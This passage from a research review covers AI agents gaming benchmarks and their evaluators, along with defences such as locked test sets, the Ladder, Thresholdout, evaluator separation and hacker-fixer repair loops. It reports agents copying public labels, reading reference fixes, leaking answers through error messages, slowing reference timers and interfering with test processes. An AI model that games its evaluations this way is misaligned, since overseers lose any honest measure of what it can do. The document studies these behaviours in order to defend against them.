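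Liu and colleagues audited 60 SWE-bench Pro trials by Qwen3.8-27B in the default setting and 60 with the repository history removed and the network blocked. In the default setting, the agent solved 39 tasks (65%) and cheated in 19 of those. It found the reference fix in the history in 17 trials, fetched source code over the network in seven and read the reference tests in 13, sometimes doing more than one of these in the same trial. In the restricted setting, it solved 30 tasks (50%) and the audit found no cheating. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a difference in pass rate that large about one time in ten. The evidence of cheating is much firmer because the auditors found it in the transcripts.

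### Answers the model remembers

None of these restrictions can remove a fix that the model learned in pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large collection of text and code. In one of Gui's runs, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that FFmpeg's developers had fixed the bug and tried to download their version. The download failed and the model worked out a fix itself, but a model that remembered the code better would not have needed the download.

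OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. But the fixes in SWE-bench Pro are also public, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that they predate the models tested. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* with the network locked, but that score does not measure how many of those fixes the model remembered.

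Remembered answers are also hard to detect in a transcript. When the network was closed and no rule forbade using remembered code, the judges used by Ludwig and colleagues found that agents did so successfully in 23% to 34% of SWE-bench Multilingual runs. People then checked 100 of the Qwen runs from this setting for successful shortcuts of any kind. They flagged 24 runs and the judges flagged 30, but only 12 runs were on both lists. The judges look for places where the agent says it remembers the code, so they can miss an agent that reproduces it without comment.

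Telling the agents to write original solutions reduced detected successes from memory to between 4% and 9%. With the network closed, however, the instruction changed pass rates by about two points or less, and two of the three models did slightly better with it. Either the remembered code had contributed little to their scores, or the agents kept using it and stopped mentioning it.

Developers can avoid the problem by using bugs that appeared after the model's training data ended, or code that was never public. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench continually collect new bugs for this purpose. Their tasks must be newer than each model tested, so developers have to keep replacing them as new models appear.

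## Visible scores and leakage through repeated feedback

An agent can learn about a hidden test set from its scores alone, even if the set is new and no file or website contains the answers. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, so over many rounds the agent can fit its work to those particular items. The problem is worse when the agent can also read the answers and a user keeps asking it to raise the score. AgentPressureBench, a benchmark from April 2026, tests this case and uses a private score to measure how much of each gain was real.

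### A user who keeps asking for a higher score

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) builds its benchmark from 34 machine-learning datasets, most of them from Kaggle. Ten tasks use tables, twelve use text and twelve use images. Each task is a small repository with a weak but working program for the agent to improve. The data are split into a training set, a public evaluation set with its labels in the workspace, and a private evaluation set that the agent never sees. From the prompt, the agent learns that the public file includes labels and that a hidden evaluator will also score the program on a private set. The default prompt does not forbid using the public labels.

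A run lasts up to 30 rounds. In each round the agent edits the program and starts an evaluation, which computes both scores. A simulated user then reports the public score and demands a better one, or ends the run if the score is perfect. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, for 1,326 runs.

A language-model judge, GPT-5.4, marked a run as exploitative if the code from at least one round used the public labels as a shortcut. It found 403 such runs (30%), spread over all 34 tasks and twelve of the thirteen agents. The paper's conclusion gives 462, but 403 fits the other results better, because the rates for the GPT and Claude models imply about 388 exploitative runs and the remaining four models rarely exploited the labels. People checked 214 rounds and agreed with the judge on 197. The judge had missed 15 cases and raised two false alarms, so the true count is probably higher.

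In a simpler pilot experiment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote a single program to predict income from census data, in five runs of up to ten rounds. All ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the public set, while private accuracy stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 first exploited the labels in round 1.4 on average, so at least three of its five runs did so in the first round, before the user had reported a score or asked for a better one.

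### Copying labels and training on them

Chen and colleagues sorted the 1,107 exploitative rounds by what the code did. Some rounds belong to more than one category.

| Form of exploitation | Share of exploitative rounds |
|---|---|
| Copying the public labels into the predictions | 52.6% |
| Training the model on the public labels | 47.0% |
| Other shortcuts | 14.4% |
| Tuning the model's settings on the public labels | 9.6% |

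The GPT models copied labels in 94.1% of their exploitative rounds, and the Claude models trained on the labels in 70.8% of theirs. Copying usually produces a perfect score immediately, which ends the run. Training on the labels often produces an imperfect score, so exploitative Claude runs lasted longer and each contributed more rounds to the table.

The low figure for tuning depends partly on what the judges counted. In the pilot, the judge's instructions allowed ordinary tuning on the public set, and the table covers only rounds that a judge had marked as exploitative. An agent that tries many settings and keeps whichever scores best may therefore not be counted, although its public score is also inflated.

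Copying the labels can produce a large gap between an agent's public and private scores or almost none, so a small gap does not prove that the agent didn't copy them. In a task to locate characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the labels and finished with a public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also copied the labels in a task to convert written Russian into its spoken form, but its scores were 1.00 and 0.97 because its ordinary method already worked well.

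### Capability, pressure and instructions

More capable agents exploited more often. Chen and colleagues ranked the agents by their best private scores and compared this ranking with their exploitation rates. The rank correlation (1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated) peaked at 0.77 after five rounds and was 0.72 after all 30.

Much of this may come from a divide between two groups of models. On a capability scale from 0 to 1, the GPT models averaged 0.62 and the Claude models 0.58. The other four models, which rarely exploited, must have averaged about 0.28 if every agent had a score on every task. The link looks weaker among the stronger models. GPT-5.4 exploited in 97.1% of its runs, though its capability score was only 0.58. Chen and colleagues note that its runs often ended early with a perfect public score, which left little time for real improvement.

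To test the effect of pressure, they varied the user's tone on three tasks with four agents, which gives twelve runs per setting.

| User's tone | Runs exploited by round 5 | Mean round of first exploitation | Private performance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (encouraging) | 3 of 12 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Medium (firm) | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| High (demanding, the default) | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
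| Extra high (abusive) | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

If tone made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the encouraging and demanding users would appear by chance about 4% of the time. The apparent improvement with an abusive user is much weaker evidence, because a difference of that size would appear by chance about 20% of the time.

Instructions had a larger effect. Under the default prompt, agents exploited the labels in all twelve runs. When the prompt described the public set as a held-out test for evaluation "rather than training or tuning data", they did so in nine. When it explicitly banned using the labels for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction, they did so in one. With only twelve runs, the true rate under the ban could be as high as 35%.

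Claude Opus 4.6 exploited a gap in the milder wording. It wrote that it should not train on the labels, then copied them straight into its predictions. Under the explicit ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began planning the same shortcut but dropped it after rereading the instruction. Such bans do not always work so well. The rule against shortcuts that Prasad and colleagues tried had only a small effect. Removing the labels from the workspace would stop agents from copying them whatever the prompt said, but agents would still receive scores.

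### What a hundred scores reveal

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a participant in a machine-learning competition can extract hidden labels from scores without any skill at the task. In a version of the attack that is easy to calculate, the participant starts by filling in k answer sheets at random, and an evaluator scores each one against n hidden yes-or-no labels.

A random sheet is right on half the labels on average, but luck moves each score slightly up or down. Reversing every answer on a sheet that scored 49% produces one that scores 51%. After all sheets below half have been reversed, each is right slightly more often than not, with an average surplus of

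1 / √(2πn),

or 1.26 percentage points when n is 1,000.

A single sheet with 51.3% accuracy is almost useless. But if all the sheets vote on each label, the expected lead of the correct answer grows in proportion to k, while the random variation in the vote grows only with √k. By the normal approximation, the majority is right on an expected share

Φ(√(2k / (πn)))

of the hidden labels, where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For 100 sheets and 1,000 labels, the square root is √(200/3,141.6) = 0.252, and Φ(0.252) is about 0.60. The combined sheet therefore scores about 60% on the hidden set. On fresh items its answers are still random, so its accuracy there is 50%.

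| Scores received | Accuracy on 1,000 hidden labels | Accuracy on 10,000 hidden labels | Accuracy on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 53% | 50% |
| 500 | 71% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 60% | 50% |

Limiting the number of scores or enlarging the hidden set weakens the attack. Rounding the scores does much less, because the vote depends only on whether each sheet scored above or below half. Blum and Hardt, who discard the worse sheets instead of reversing them, prove that the gain grows in proportion to √(k/n) as long as the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n. For 1,000 labels, that tolerance is about three percentage points, and Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places at the time.

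Small evaluation sets leak fastest. One AgentPressureBench task is to predict which Titanic passengers survived, and its public set has 45 passengers. Even if their labels were hidden, an agent could reach about 74% on this set using only the scores from 30 rounds of random answers.

An honest agent can also end up with an inflated score. Suppose it tries 30 models that are all truly 80% accurate and make independent errors. The best of them would score about 91% on 45 passengers by luck. Real models tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect. Even so, some gap between public and private scores is normal when an agent keeps its best result.

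### Reporting only clear improvements

In Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, the evaluator reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best reported score by more than a fixed margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the old best score, so most random answer sheets give the participant no new information.

The proof works by counting. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.01 a participant can see only about a hundred improvements, however many submissions it makes. The feedback can therefore take relatively few different courses, and this limits how closely the submissions can fit the hidden labels. With high probability, the reported best score differs from the true best by at most an amount of order

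(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The Ladder mechanism's error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas a majority-vote attack makes an ordinary leaderboard's error grow with the square root of that number. Hardt (2017) later used a randomised version of the Ladder in *Climbing a shaky ladder* to lower the error to order 1/n^0.4, where n is the number of test examples.

The guarantee holds for any strategy for choosing submissions. It assumes that the hidden items are independent draws from the population of interest, and it covers only the best score so far. Running a separate Ladder for each participant also assumes that nobody holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Copies of an agent that share their scores would cause the same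 problem.

The Ladder's guarantee is too weak to be useful for small test sets. With 1,000 labels and 100 submissions, even the best choice of margin guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error is below about 33 percentage points. Guaranteeing an error below five points would take about 280,000 labels. These are worst-case limits, and the Ladder did much better in a simulated attack on 4,000 labels. Blum and Hardt used a variant that sets its own margin with a statistical test, and its error was no larger than the chance error in the best random submission's score. With 100 random submissions and 1,000 labels, the best would score about 54% by chance, compared with 60% for the majority vote.

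To see how much the Ladder would harm honest participants, Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions. The rankings hardly changed, with only a few swaps among the top ten. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm but not how well it reduces overfitting.

The Ladder suits a leaderboard better than reinforcement learning. A training algorithm needs scores that distinguish good attempts from bad ones, but the Ladder returns the same best score for most attempts, which provides very little training signal.

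### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, address the broader problem of checking many findings against the same holdout set (data kept aside for testing). In their example, an analyst overfits to the holdout set without attacking it. The analyst has 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 random features unrelated to the label. The analyst keeps features that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, then builds a classifier from the 500 strongest. Its accuracy appears to be over 63% on both sets, although no classifier can truly do better than 50%.

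Their method, Thresholdout, gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout set. For each query, such as a classifier's accuracy, it computes the value on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two values are close, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The threshold is also noisy, so the analyst can't tell exactly where it lies. Once the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering queries.

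Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer it gives before the budget runs out is close to the true population value. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of overfitted queries grows more slowly than the square of that size. The guarantee assumes independent draws from one population, queries with values between 0 and 1, and an analyst who can reach the holdout data only through Thresholdout. The Ladder, by contrast, lets participants see the test inputs and withholds only the labels.

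Because the constants in its proof are so large, the theorem requires about 55 million holdout items to keep 100 answers within five percentage points with 95% confidence, allowing for ten overfitted queries. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiment than the proof requires. This version still prevented the false 63%, and it found a good classifier when they made 20 of the features informative. For holdout sets of ordinary size, the support for Thresholdout therefore comes more from such experiments than from the theorem.

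### A final set that is scored once

A final test set that nobody has used during development needs no special mechanism. If an evaluator scores one finished program on 1,000 new items, the measured accuracy is within 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy with at least 95% confidence. If 100 programs are all finished before any is scored, the margin that covers all of them at once is 6.4 points. These margins hold however the agent developed the programs, even if it badly overfitted the earlier sets.

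The guarantee still requires the final items to be drawn independently from the right population, and it no longer holds if developers use the result to revise the program and then score it on the same set again. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) similarly recommends that competition organisers judge participants only on examples for which they have never reported an accuracy. Hidden unit tests also lose their value for detecting gaming if an agent keeps receiving their results.

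*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) applies this separation to coding agents. It gives a coding agent 12 or 24 hours to write another agent that solves problems in one of five fields. The coding agent can request scores on a development set as often as its time and computing budget allow, but the final score comes from a locked test set.

| Field | Development set | Locked test set |
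|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 60 problems from 2022–2023 | 60 problems from 2024–2025 |
| Science questions | 591 from Humanity's Last Exam | 198 from GPQA Diamond |
| Programming contests | 732 problems | 323 problems |
| Bug repair | 250 from SWE-bench Verified | 250 others from SWE-bench Verified |
| Command-line work | Terminal-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |

The answers to both sets stay in a separate container, which runs the submitted program and returns the results. Scoring on the test set requires a secret key, which the software puts in the agent's container only after development ends, so the agent can't get a test score early even if it knows how to request one.

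During development, Lu and colleagues give the agent its average score and also tell it which problems its program got right. This reveals answers much faster than the majority vote does. A single submission would reveal every label if the questions were yes-or-no, and three would be enough if each question had four options. The development score is therefore easy to inflate, and the credibility of the final score depends on the locked set.

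While Lu and colleagues were developing the benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex found that the evaluation service's error messages could carry hidden data, and used them to obtain all 591 science questions in the development set with their answers. The attack did not transfer to the test set, which contains different questions. In the main experiment, an auditing agent flagged five runs for cheating, but Lu and colleagues report that none of the five had inflated its test score. Three of the flagged runs, all by GPT-5.3-Codex, each had the lowest final score of the model's three runs in that field. In bug repair, for example, the flagged run scored 0.060 and the other two scored 0.412 and 0.408.

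Frequent scoring also seems to have brought little benefit. The number of evaluation requests hardly predicted the final score, but programs tended to do better when the agent worked for longer and left more time between requests. This is only a correlation, and a capable agent may simply need fewer checks, but it suggests that limiting how many development scores an agent can request might do honest agents little harm.

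These experiments do not measure how much an agent overfits when it sees only scores. Chen and colleagues report gaps between public and private scores, but their agents could read the public labels. Lu and colleagues hide the labels but do not compare development scores with test scores. In science, the gap between those scores would reflect any overfitting, but also the difference in difficulty between the two question collections. To isolate the effect of overfitting, developers would have to draw the development and test sets at random from one source, hide the labels of both from the agent, and record how the gap changes with the number of scores the agent receives.

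## Repairing evaluators by attacking them repeatedly

An agent can learn an evaluator's weaknesses from repeated feedback, and developers can use the same process to find and repair those weaknesses first. Zhong, Segal and colleagues automated this process with language models in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (June 2026).

The team first audited 1,968 command-line tasks from five collections, including Terminal-Bench. They told three frontier models to pass each task without doing the intended work, giving them the task description but not the evaluator's code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%).

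Many of these evaluators had several independent weaknesses. For example, one task was to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Its evaluator relied on the list of installed packages, the name of a running process and the output of a program that the agent could replace. Models exploited each of these separately, so fixing only one would have left the other two exploitable.

### Attack, repair and check

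The hacker-fixer loop uses three agents. The hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task, the fixer repairs the evaluator, and the solver checks that an honest solution still passes. Before the loop starts, the solver gets up to four attempts at the original task. If it fails them all, the researchers exclude the task, because they could not attribute a later failure to a repair.

Each round starts with up to three attacks. After a failed attack, the hacker receives a summary of what went wrong. If all three fail, the loop stops and labels the evaluator "robust".

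If an attack succeeds, the fixer studies it and edits a copy of the evaluator to block it. The fixer can change the tests and the environment but not the task's instructions. It can also report that the hacker solved the task legitimately, in which case no repair is needed.

The solver then attempts the task with the edited evaluator. If the solver passes, the software keeps the repair and the next round attacks the new version. If the solver fails, the software discards the repair and gives the fixer a record of the failure. The loop runs for up to ten rounds.

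Without the solver, the fixer could block every attack by writing an evaluator that rejects every submission. The BenchJack audit also alternated attacks and repairs, but it measured only how many tasks its exploits could still pass without solving them.

### Reading the evaluator and sharing repairs

Developers have to repair an evaluator with the models they have, but stronger models may attack it later. To reproduce this gap, Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash in the repair loop and tested the result with stronger models, mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro. They call this weak-to-strong hardening.

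To compensate for the weaker model, they let the hacker read the evaluator's code, while the stronger attackers in the final test could not. The benefit is clear in an example from KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors. Its score is the speedup over a reference program:

speedup = reference time / submitted program's time.

An agent can therefore raise its score by making the reference slower. A hacker that had read the evaluator did this and got a reported speedup of 93,862. The method doesn't strictly require access to the evaluator's code, but none of 49 attempts without access used it.

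When a fixer finds a repair that would help other tasks, it adds the repair to a shared code repository, and the fixers for those tasks merge it into their own evaluators. After a round spent merging repairs, a task must run its own attack in the next round, so that its evaluator doesn't depend entirely on repairs from other tasks.

### One shared evaluator or many separate ones

The loop worked much better on KernelBench than on Terminal-Bench. The known exploits in the final test came from published reports, with 15 strategies for KernelBench and eight for Terminal-Bench.

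| Gemini 3.1 Pro, per attempt | KernelBench before | KernelBench after | Terminal-Bench before | Terminal-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using known exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions accepted | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The 100 KernelBench tasks in the experiment share the same evaluation code, which compiles the submitted program, compares its output with the reference and measures its speed. An attack on one task can therefore reveal a weakness that affects all of them, and a single repair can fix it for every task. With up to ten attack rounds per task, the shared evaluator could benefit from as many as 1,000 rounds. For the task that Zhong and colleagues used in the final test, the repaired evaluator combined 15 changes, all from 13 other tasks.

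Each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests. Fixers can share repairs to the common code that starts the tests, but a better check of a disk-cloning program doesn't help with a task about network traffic. Most weaknesses therefore have to be found and repaired task by task.

Where the evaluator runs also matters. In this experiment, Terminal-Bench's tests still ran in the agent's container, and all eight known exploits worked because the evaluator relied on programs or processes there. The most successful exploit used a process that the agent had left running, and its success rate fell only from 87% to 73%. As in the BenchJack audit, repairs inside a shared container added code that the agent could interfere with.

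Sharing repairs may even have weakened Terminal-Bench when the hacker could not see the evaluator's code. The success rate of known exploits rose from 43% to 51%, counting only attacks that a language-model judge confirmed. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this hacker never tried such exploits, so the fixers did not block them and added commands that the exploits could hijack.

Some weaknesses cannot be fixed by changing the tests. In one task, the agent must erase a file by overwriting it several times, but inside the container the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. The evaluator would need access to the underlying storage to tell them apart.

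The 0% for KernelBench also comes from only one task, chosen because the others share its evaluator, and from attackers that could not read the code. The researchers collected the attacks once and scored them against each repaired version, so the test does not cover an attacker that adapts to the repairs.

### What separation stops

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues added a step before the loop. Their software moves the evaluator into a fresh container that the agent never had access to, and copies over only the files the agent was supposed to produce.

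The software identifies these files by running the reference solution in a temporary container and recording which files the solution changes. The first list is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working folder. The fixer can later shorten this list as well as repair the tests.

GPT-5.6-Luna then ran the loop on Terminal-Bench tasks for up to 15 rounds and could read the evaluator throughout. Zeng and colleagues tested the results on 102 tasks with three stronger attackers, each making three attempts per task in every condition. They counted an attack as successful if it earned full reward and another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judged that the attacker had cheated. The figures below are per attempt, for Claude Opus 5.

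| Attacker's knowledge | Original evaluator | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| No hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| The evaluator's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts accepted | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Running the tests in a separate container stopped most of the eight known exploits but barely slowed the attacker that could read the evaluator. The exploits, which were also used in the June study, depend on interfering with programs in the same container as the tests, so they have little to interfere with once the tests are moved. An attacker that can read the evaluator can instead look for a file that will pass in the new container, such as a fabricated report that satisfies a weak test, or put harmful code in a program that the tests have to run.

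After separation, the attacker given the eight exploits as hints did worse than the one without hints. The hints described weaknesses that no longer existed and may have distracted it from the remaining ones. A developer who tests an evaluator only against published exploits could therefore greatly overestimate its security.

The result was similar for the other two evaluator-aware attackers. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate rose from 82.4% to 89.9% after separation, then fell to 49.3% after the loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 83.3% to 78.4% after separation and to 40.2% after the loop.

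Opus 5's attacks succeeded 63.1% of the time on average, but results differed sharply between tasks. All 193 successes, out of 306 attempts, were on 73 of the 102 tasks, where 88% of attempts succeeded. All three attempts failed on each of the other 29 tasks. The loop made some evaluators much harder to attack but left others almost as vulnerable as before.

The later work also qualifies the June result for KernelBench. Across 53 tasks with separated and repaired evaluators, Opus 5's attacks never succeeded when it had no hints or was given known exploits, but 81.1% succeeded when it could read the evaluator. In one task, the loop had labelled the evaluator robust after five repairs. Opus 5 then avoided the timer by moving the calculation to the CPU, because the timer measured only GPU work.

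The most relevant rate depends on where developers use the evaluator. An attacker may know a public benchmark's code, so the evaluator-aware rate is the safer guide there. An agent in a private training environment is more like the attacker without hints, although it can learn about the evaluator from thousands of rewards.

### One repair or many rounds

Zeng and colleagues compared the loop with a single repair. They attacked each separated evaluator up to 45 times, collected up to 15 successful attacks and had the fixer address them all at once. They ran this repair both with and without the checks that protect honest solutions.

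| Defence, tested with Claude Opus 5 | Known exploits | No hints | Evaluator-aware | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 18.3% | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair, with checks | 15.4% | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, without checks | 8.8% | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Loop after 2 rounds | 10.5% | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Loop after 15 rounds | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

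In their main discussion, Zeng and colleagues compare the loop's 63.1% with 72.5% for a one-time repair without checks, which also rejected many more honest attempts. The loop's advantage over the one-time repair with checks is about 20 percentage points.

Part of the loop's advantage may come from extra computing. The loop cost an estimated $1.45 per task in model fees and the one-time repair $0.24, although these estimates leave out some calls, including those to judges. But after two rounds, which allow at most six attacks on each task, the loop was already ahead of the one-time repair with checks. This suggests that the timing of the attacks matters, since attacks on the old evaluator cannot reveal weaknesses that first appear or become useful after a repair.

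In a task from Astropy, for example, the first successful attack worked because the software copied the whole working folder, including tests that the agent could replace. The fixer changed the software to copy only the solution file and added protected tests. But the submitted code could disable the NumPy comparison function that those tests relied on. The fixer wrote a separate function, the hacker overwrote that too, and the fixer then built the comparisons directly into the tests. In later attacks, the hacker invented answers for the test cases or ended the tests early.

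The one-time repair also added protected tests, but they still depended on NumPy's function. Opus 5 beat the resulting evaluator in all three evaluator-aware attempts, but did not beat the loop's final version in any.

Later rounds brought smaller gains. The success rate of attackers that could read the evaluator fell by 19 points in the first two rounds but only about 4 in the last five. For attackers without hints, the rate was 13.1% after five rounds and 12.1% after 15. Long runs therefore helped mainly against attackers that could read the evaluator.

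Zeng and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Evaluator-aware success after the loop rose to 86.6% when the fixer could not change the list of copied files, 91.2% when the hacker could not read the evaluator, and 92.8% when the evaluator stayed in the agent's container. In that last case, known exploits still succeeded in 82.0% of attempts. This fits the weak result on Terminal-Bench in June and suggests that developers should move the evaluator out of the agent's container before spending money on repairs.

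The label "robust" is weak evidence because it can rest on as few as three failed attacks. By the Wilson formula used earlier, zero successes in three independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 56%. Results for individual tasks in the final test need the same caution, since each task was also attacked three times. Opus 5 had broken 295 evaluators without hints across Terminal-Bench, KernelBench and SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. After the loop, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them (68%).

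Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs the evaluator in its own container and keeps the agents' output, so the developers can rescore old runs after repairing the evaluator. Since version 4.0, the version number has shown whether a change requires new runs or only new scores. Closing a reward hack in the evaluator requires only new scores. According to Zeng and colleagues, Terminal-Bench has also adopted an earlier version of the loop to audit its tasks.

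### Repairs that reject honest work

In the June experiment on KernelBench, the check on honest solutions was too narrow. To save time, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with the reference solution, which never used a standard function for loading custom graphics code, although the task's instructions recommended it. When repairs blocked that function, the reference still passed, so the loop did not detect the problem.

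The final evaluator blocked every attack in the test but also rejected every honest solution. After the loop, the researchers showed a fixer one rejected solution and asked it to loosen the evaluator as little as possible. The evaluator then accepted 98% of honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, and still blocked every attack.

By contrast, loosening the earlier version from after round 5 raised Gemini's success without hints from 0% to 61%. That version had resisted attacks largely by rejecting everything.

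The shared pool also spread the faulty repairs. In round 11, the fixer corrected an imported repair that blocked honest solutions, but in the next two rounds it merged the faulty version again from other tasks.

The Terminal-Bench experiment used a language-model solver, but the share of honest attempts accepted still fell by 11 percentage points. In a task to debug a statistical program, the fixer added tests that compared intermediate values with the reference solution. These tests caught programs that falsely reported success, but they also rejected legitimate solutions that used a slightly different formula. One successful solver shows only that the tests accept one legitimate solution, so they may still reject others.

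Zeng and colleagues therefore require each repair to pass three checks. A language model reviews the changes and rejects any that remove a substantive test or alter what counts as completing the task. The software then replays earlier honest solutions, all of which must pass. Finally, a new solver attempts the task without seeing the reference solution or the evaluator.

The new solver can find problems that the saved solutions miss. In a task to build an image classifier, a repair accepted all 11 saved solutions but left a program file off the list of files to copy. The new solver's launcher failed because it needed that file. The software rejected the repair, and the fixer put the file back on the list and kept the new protection against cheating.

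Without any checks, the evaluator accepted only 71.2% of Opus 5's honest attempts, compared with 91.2% for the full method. Evaluator-aware attacks succeeded slightly less often without the checks (57.5% against 63.1%), but this is a small improvement for the loss of a fifth of the honest passes.

The benefit of each check is harder to isolate. Removing only the replay lowered honest acceptance to 87.6%. Removing only the review or only the new solver did not lower it, perhaps because the remaining checks caught the same faults, but either removal made the evaluator more vulnerable to attack. Evaluator-aware success was 66.3% without the review and 73.2% without the new solver.

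Honest acceptance is also an imperfect measure of fairness. Zeng and colleagues counted every honest attempt that received full reward without judging whether the work was correct, so some of the small fall on Terminal-Bench may come from repaired tests rejecting bad work that the original tests had accepted. Luna could solve all 102 tasks, so they provide little evidence about harder ones. Acceptance fell more on SETA, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini.

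### Thirteen or 47 hackable tasks

Both papers report an audit of the same five collections, but their counts of hackable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 differ. Zhong and colleagues count 13 of its 89 tasks (15%), and Zeng and colleagues count 47 (53%). *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), the April paper that accompanies the published data, lists 14.

| Paper | Hackable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Hackable tasks in all five collections | Cheating runs |
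|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminal Wrench*, April | 14 of 89 | 331 | 3,632 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 13 of 89 | 323 | 3,632 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 47 of 89 | 409 | 3,632 |

New attacks are unlikely to explain the difference between the June and October papers' totals of hackable tasks, because the number of cheating runs is the same in both. Both totals also include 238 SETA tasks, so the whole difference comes from the other four collections, where the count rises from 85 to 171.

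Overlap between the collections explains a smaller discrepancy, between the June total of 1,968 tasks and the 1,860 in the October paper. Terminal-Bench 2.0 shares 88 tasks with the original Terminal-Bench, and another collection shares 20. The June total counts these 108 tasks twice. Double counting cannot explain the 171, however, because *Terminal Wrench* lists only 107 hackable tasks in those four collections even with overlaps included.

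The October paper may use a looser rule for what counts as hackable. Bercovich and colleagues first ran more than 40,000 attacks and found at least one hack on 395 tasks. They then attacked those tasks more thoroughly and confirmed that 331 were hackable. Including the unconfirmed tasks would raise the count from 331 to 395, which is still below 409. Neither later paper explains the change, so the rise from 13 to 47 is not evidence that the benchmark became easier to cheat or that attackers improved.

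Even the count of 47 may be too low for an attacker that can read the evaluator, since none of the models in the audit could read it. The counts may also be out of date. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which plants known weaknesses in tasks to measure cheating, reports that the developers revised 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1 after a community review.

### How the judge affects the figures

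The judge separates hacks from legitimate solutions, because some models solve the task honestly even when told to cheat. In *Terminal Wrench*, Claude Opus 4.6 passed in 2,146 attacks, and the judge classified 1,027 of these (48%) as legitimate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it classified 38 of 1,533 passes (2%) as legitimate. Counting every pass as a hack would nearly double Opus's hack rate and hardly change Gemini's, so comparisons between models depend heavily on the judge.

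In the June results for Terminal-Bench, the loop helped with or without this filter, but by fewer percentage points with it. Counting every pass, the loop reduced success without hints from 39.2% to 16.7%. Counting only hacks confirmed by the judge, success fell from 31.5% to 12.7%. The fall for known exploits was 11.0 points without the filter and 6.5 with it.

Sol's errors distort the comparison between the original and repaired evaluators more if their rate changes with the repairs than if it stays constant. After the fixer has blocked the crude attacks, more of the remaining ones may resemble genuine work, such as a method that is too simple but happens to pass. Bercovich and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy fell most on attacks of this kind when they removed explicit references to hacking. If Sol mistakes such attacks for honest solutions, the measured attack success rates after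 the loop will be too low and the loop will look more effective than it is. Sol could also mistake an unusual but valid solution for a hack.

If the loop's judge mistakes a hack for honest work, the fixer never receives the hack and the weakness remains.

People checked 49 tasks from the audit and found no false alarms, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. They did not look for hacks that the judge had missed, and they did not check Sol's verdicts on the repaired evaluators. Sol was also one of the three attackers in the October experiment, so it judged its own attempts. Checking a random sample of its verdicts by hand in each condition would give a better estimate of its error rate.

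The attackers in these experiments also had little reason to hide what they were doing. Bercovich and colleagues tested how much a judge relies on the agent's own explanations. At a false alarm rate of 5% on honest runs, the judge caught 82% of hacks in the full transcripts, 62% after a model had rewritten the explanations to remove references to hacking, and 44% when only the actions and their results remained.

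Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, found that about a third of the rewritten transcripts still seemed to mention the instruction to cheat. After they removed those transcripts, the judge caught 71% of hacks in their test set, so such mentions do not seem to explain its success. Their own small detector caught 83%, but only 9% when they removed the agent's explanations. A version trained on actions alone caught 23%.

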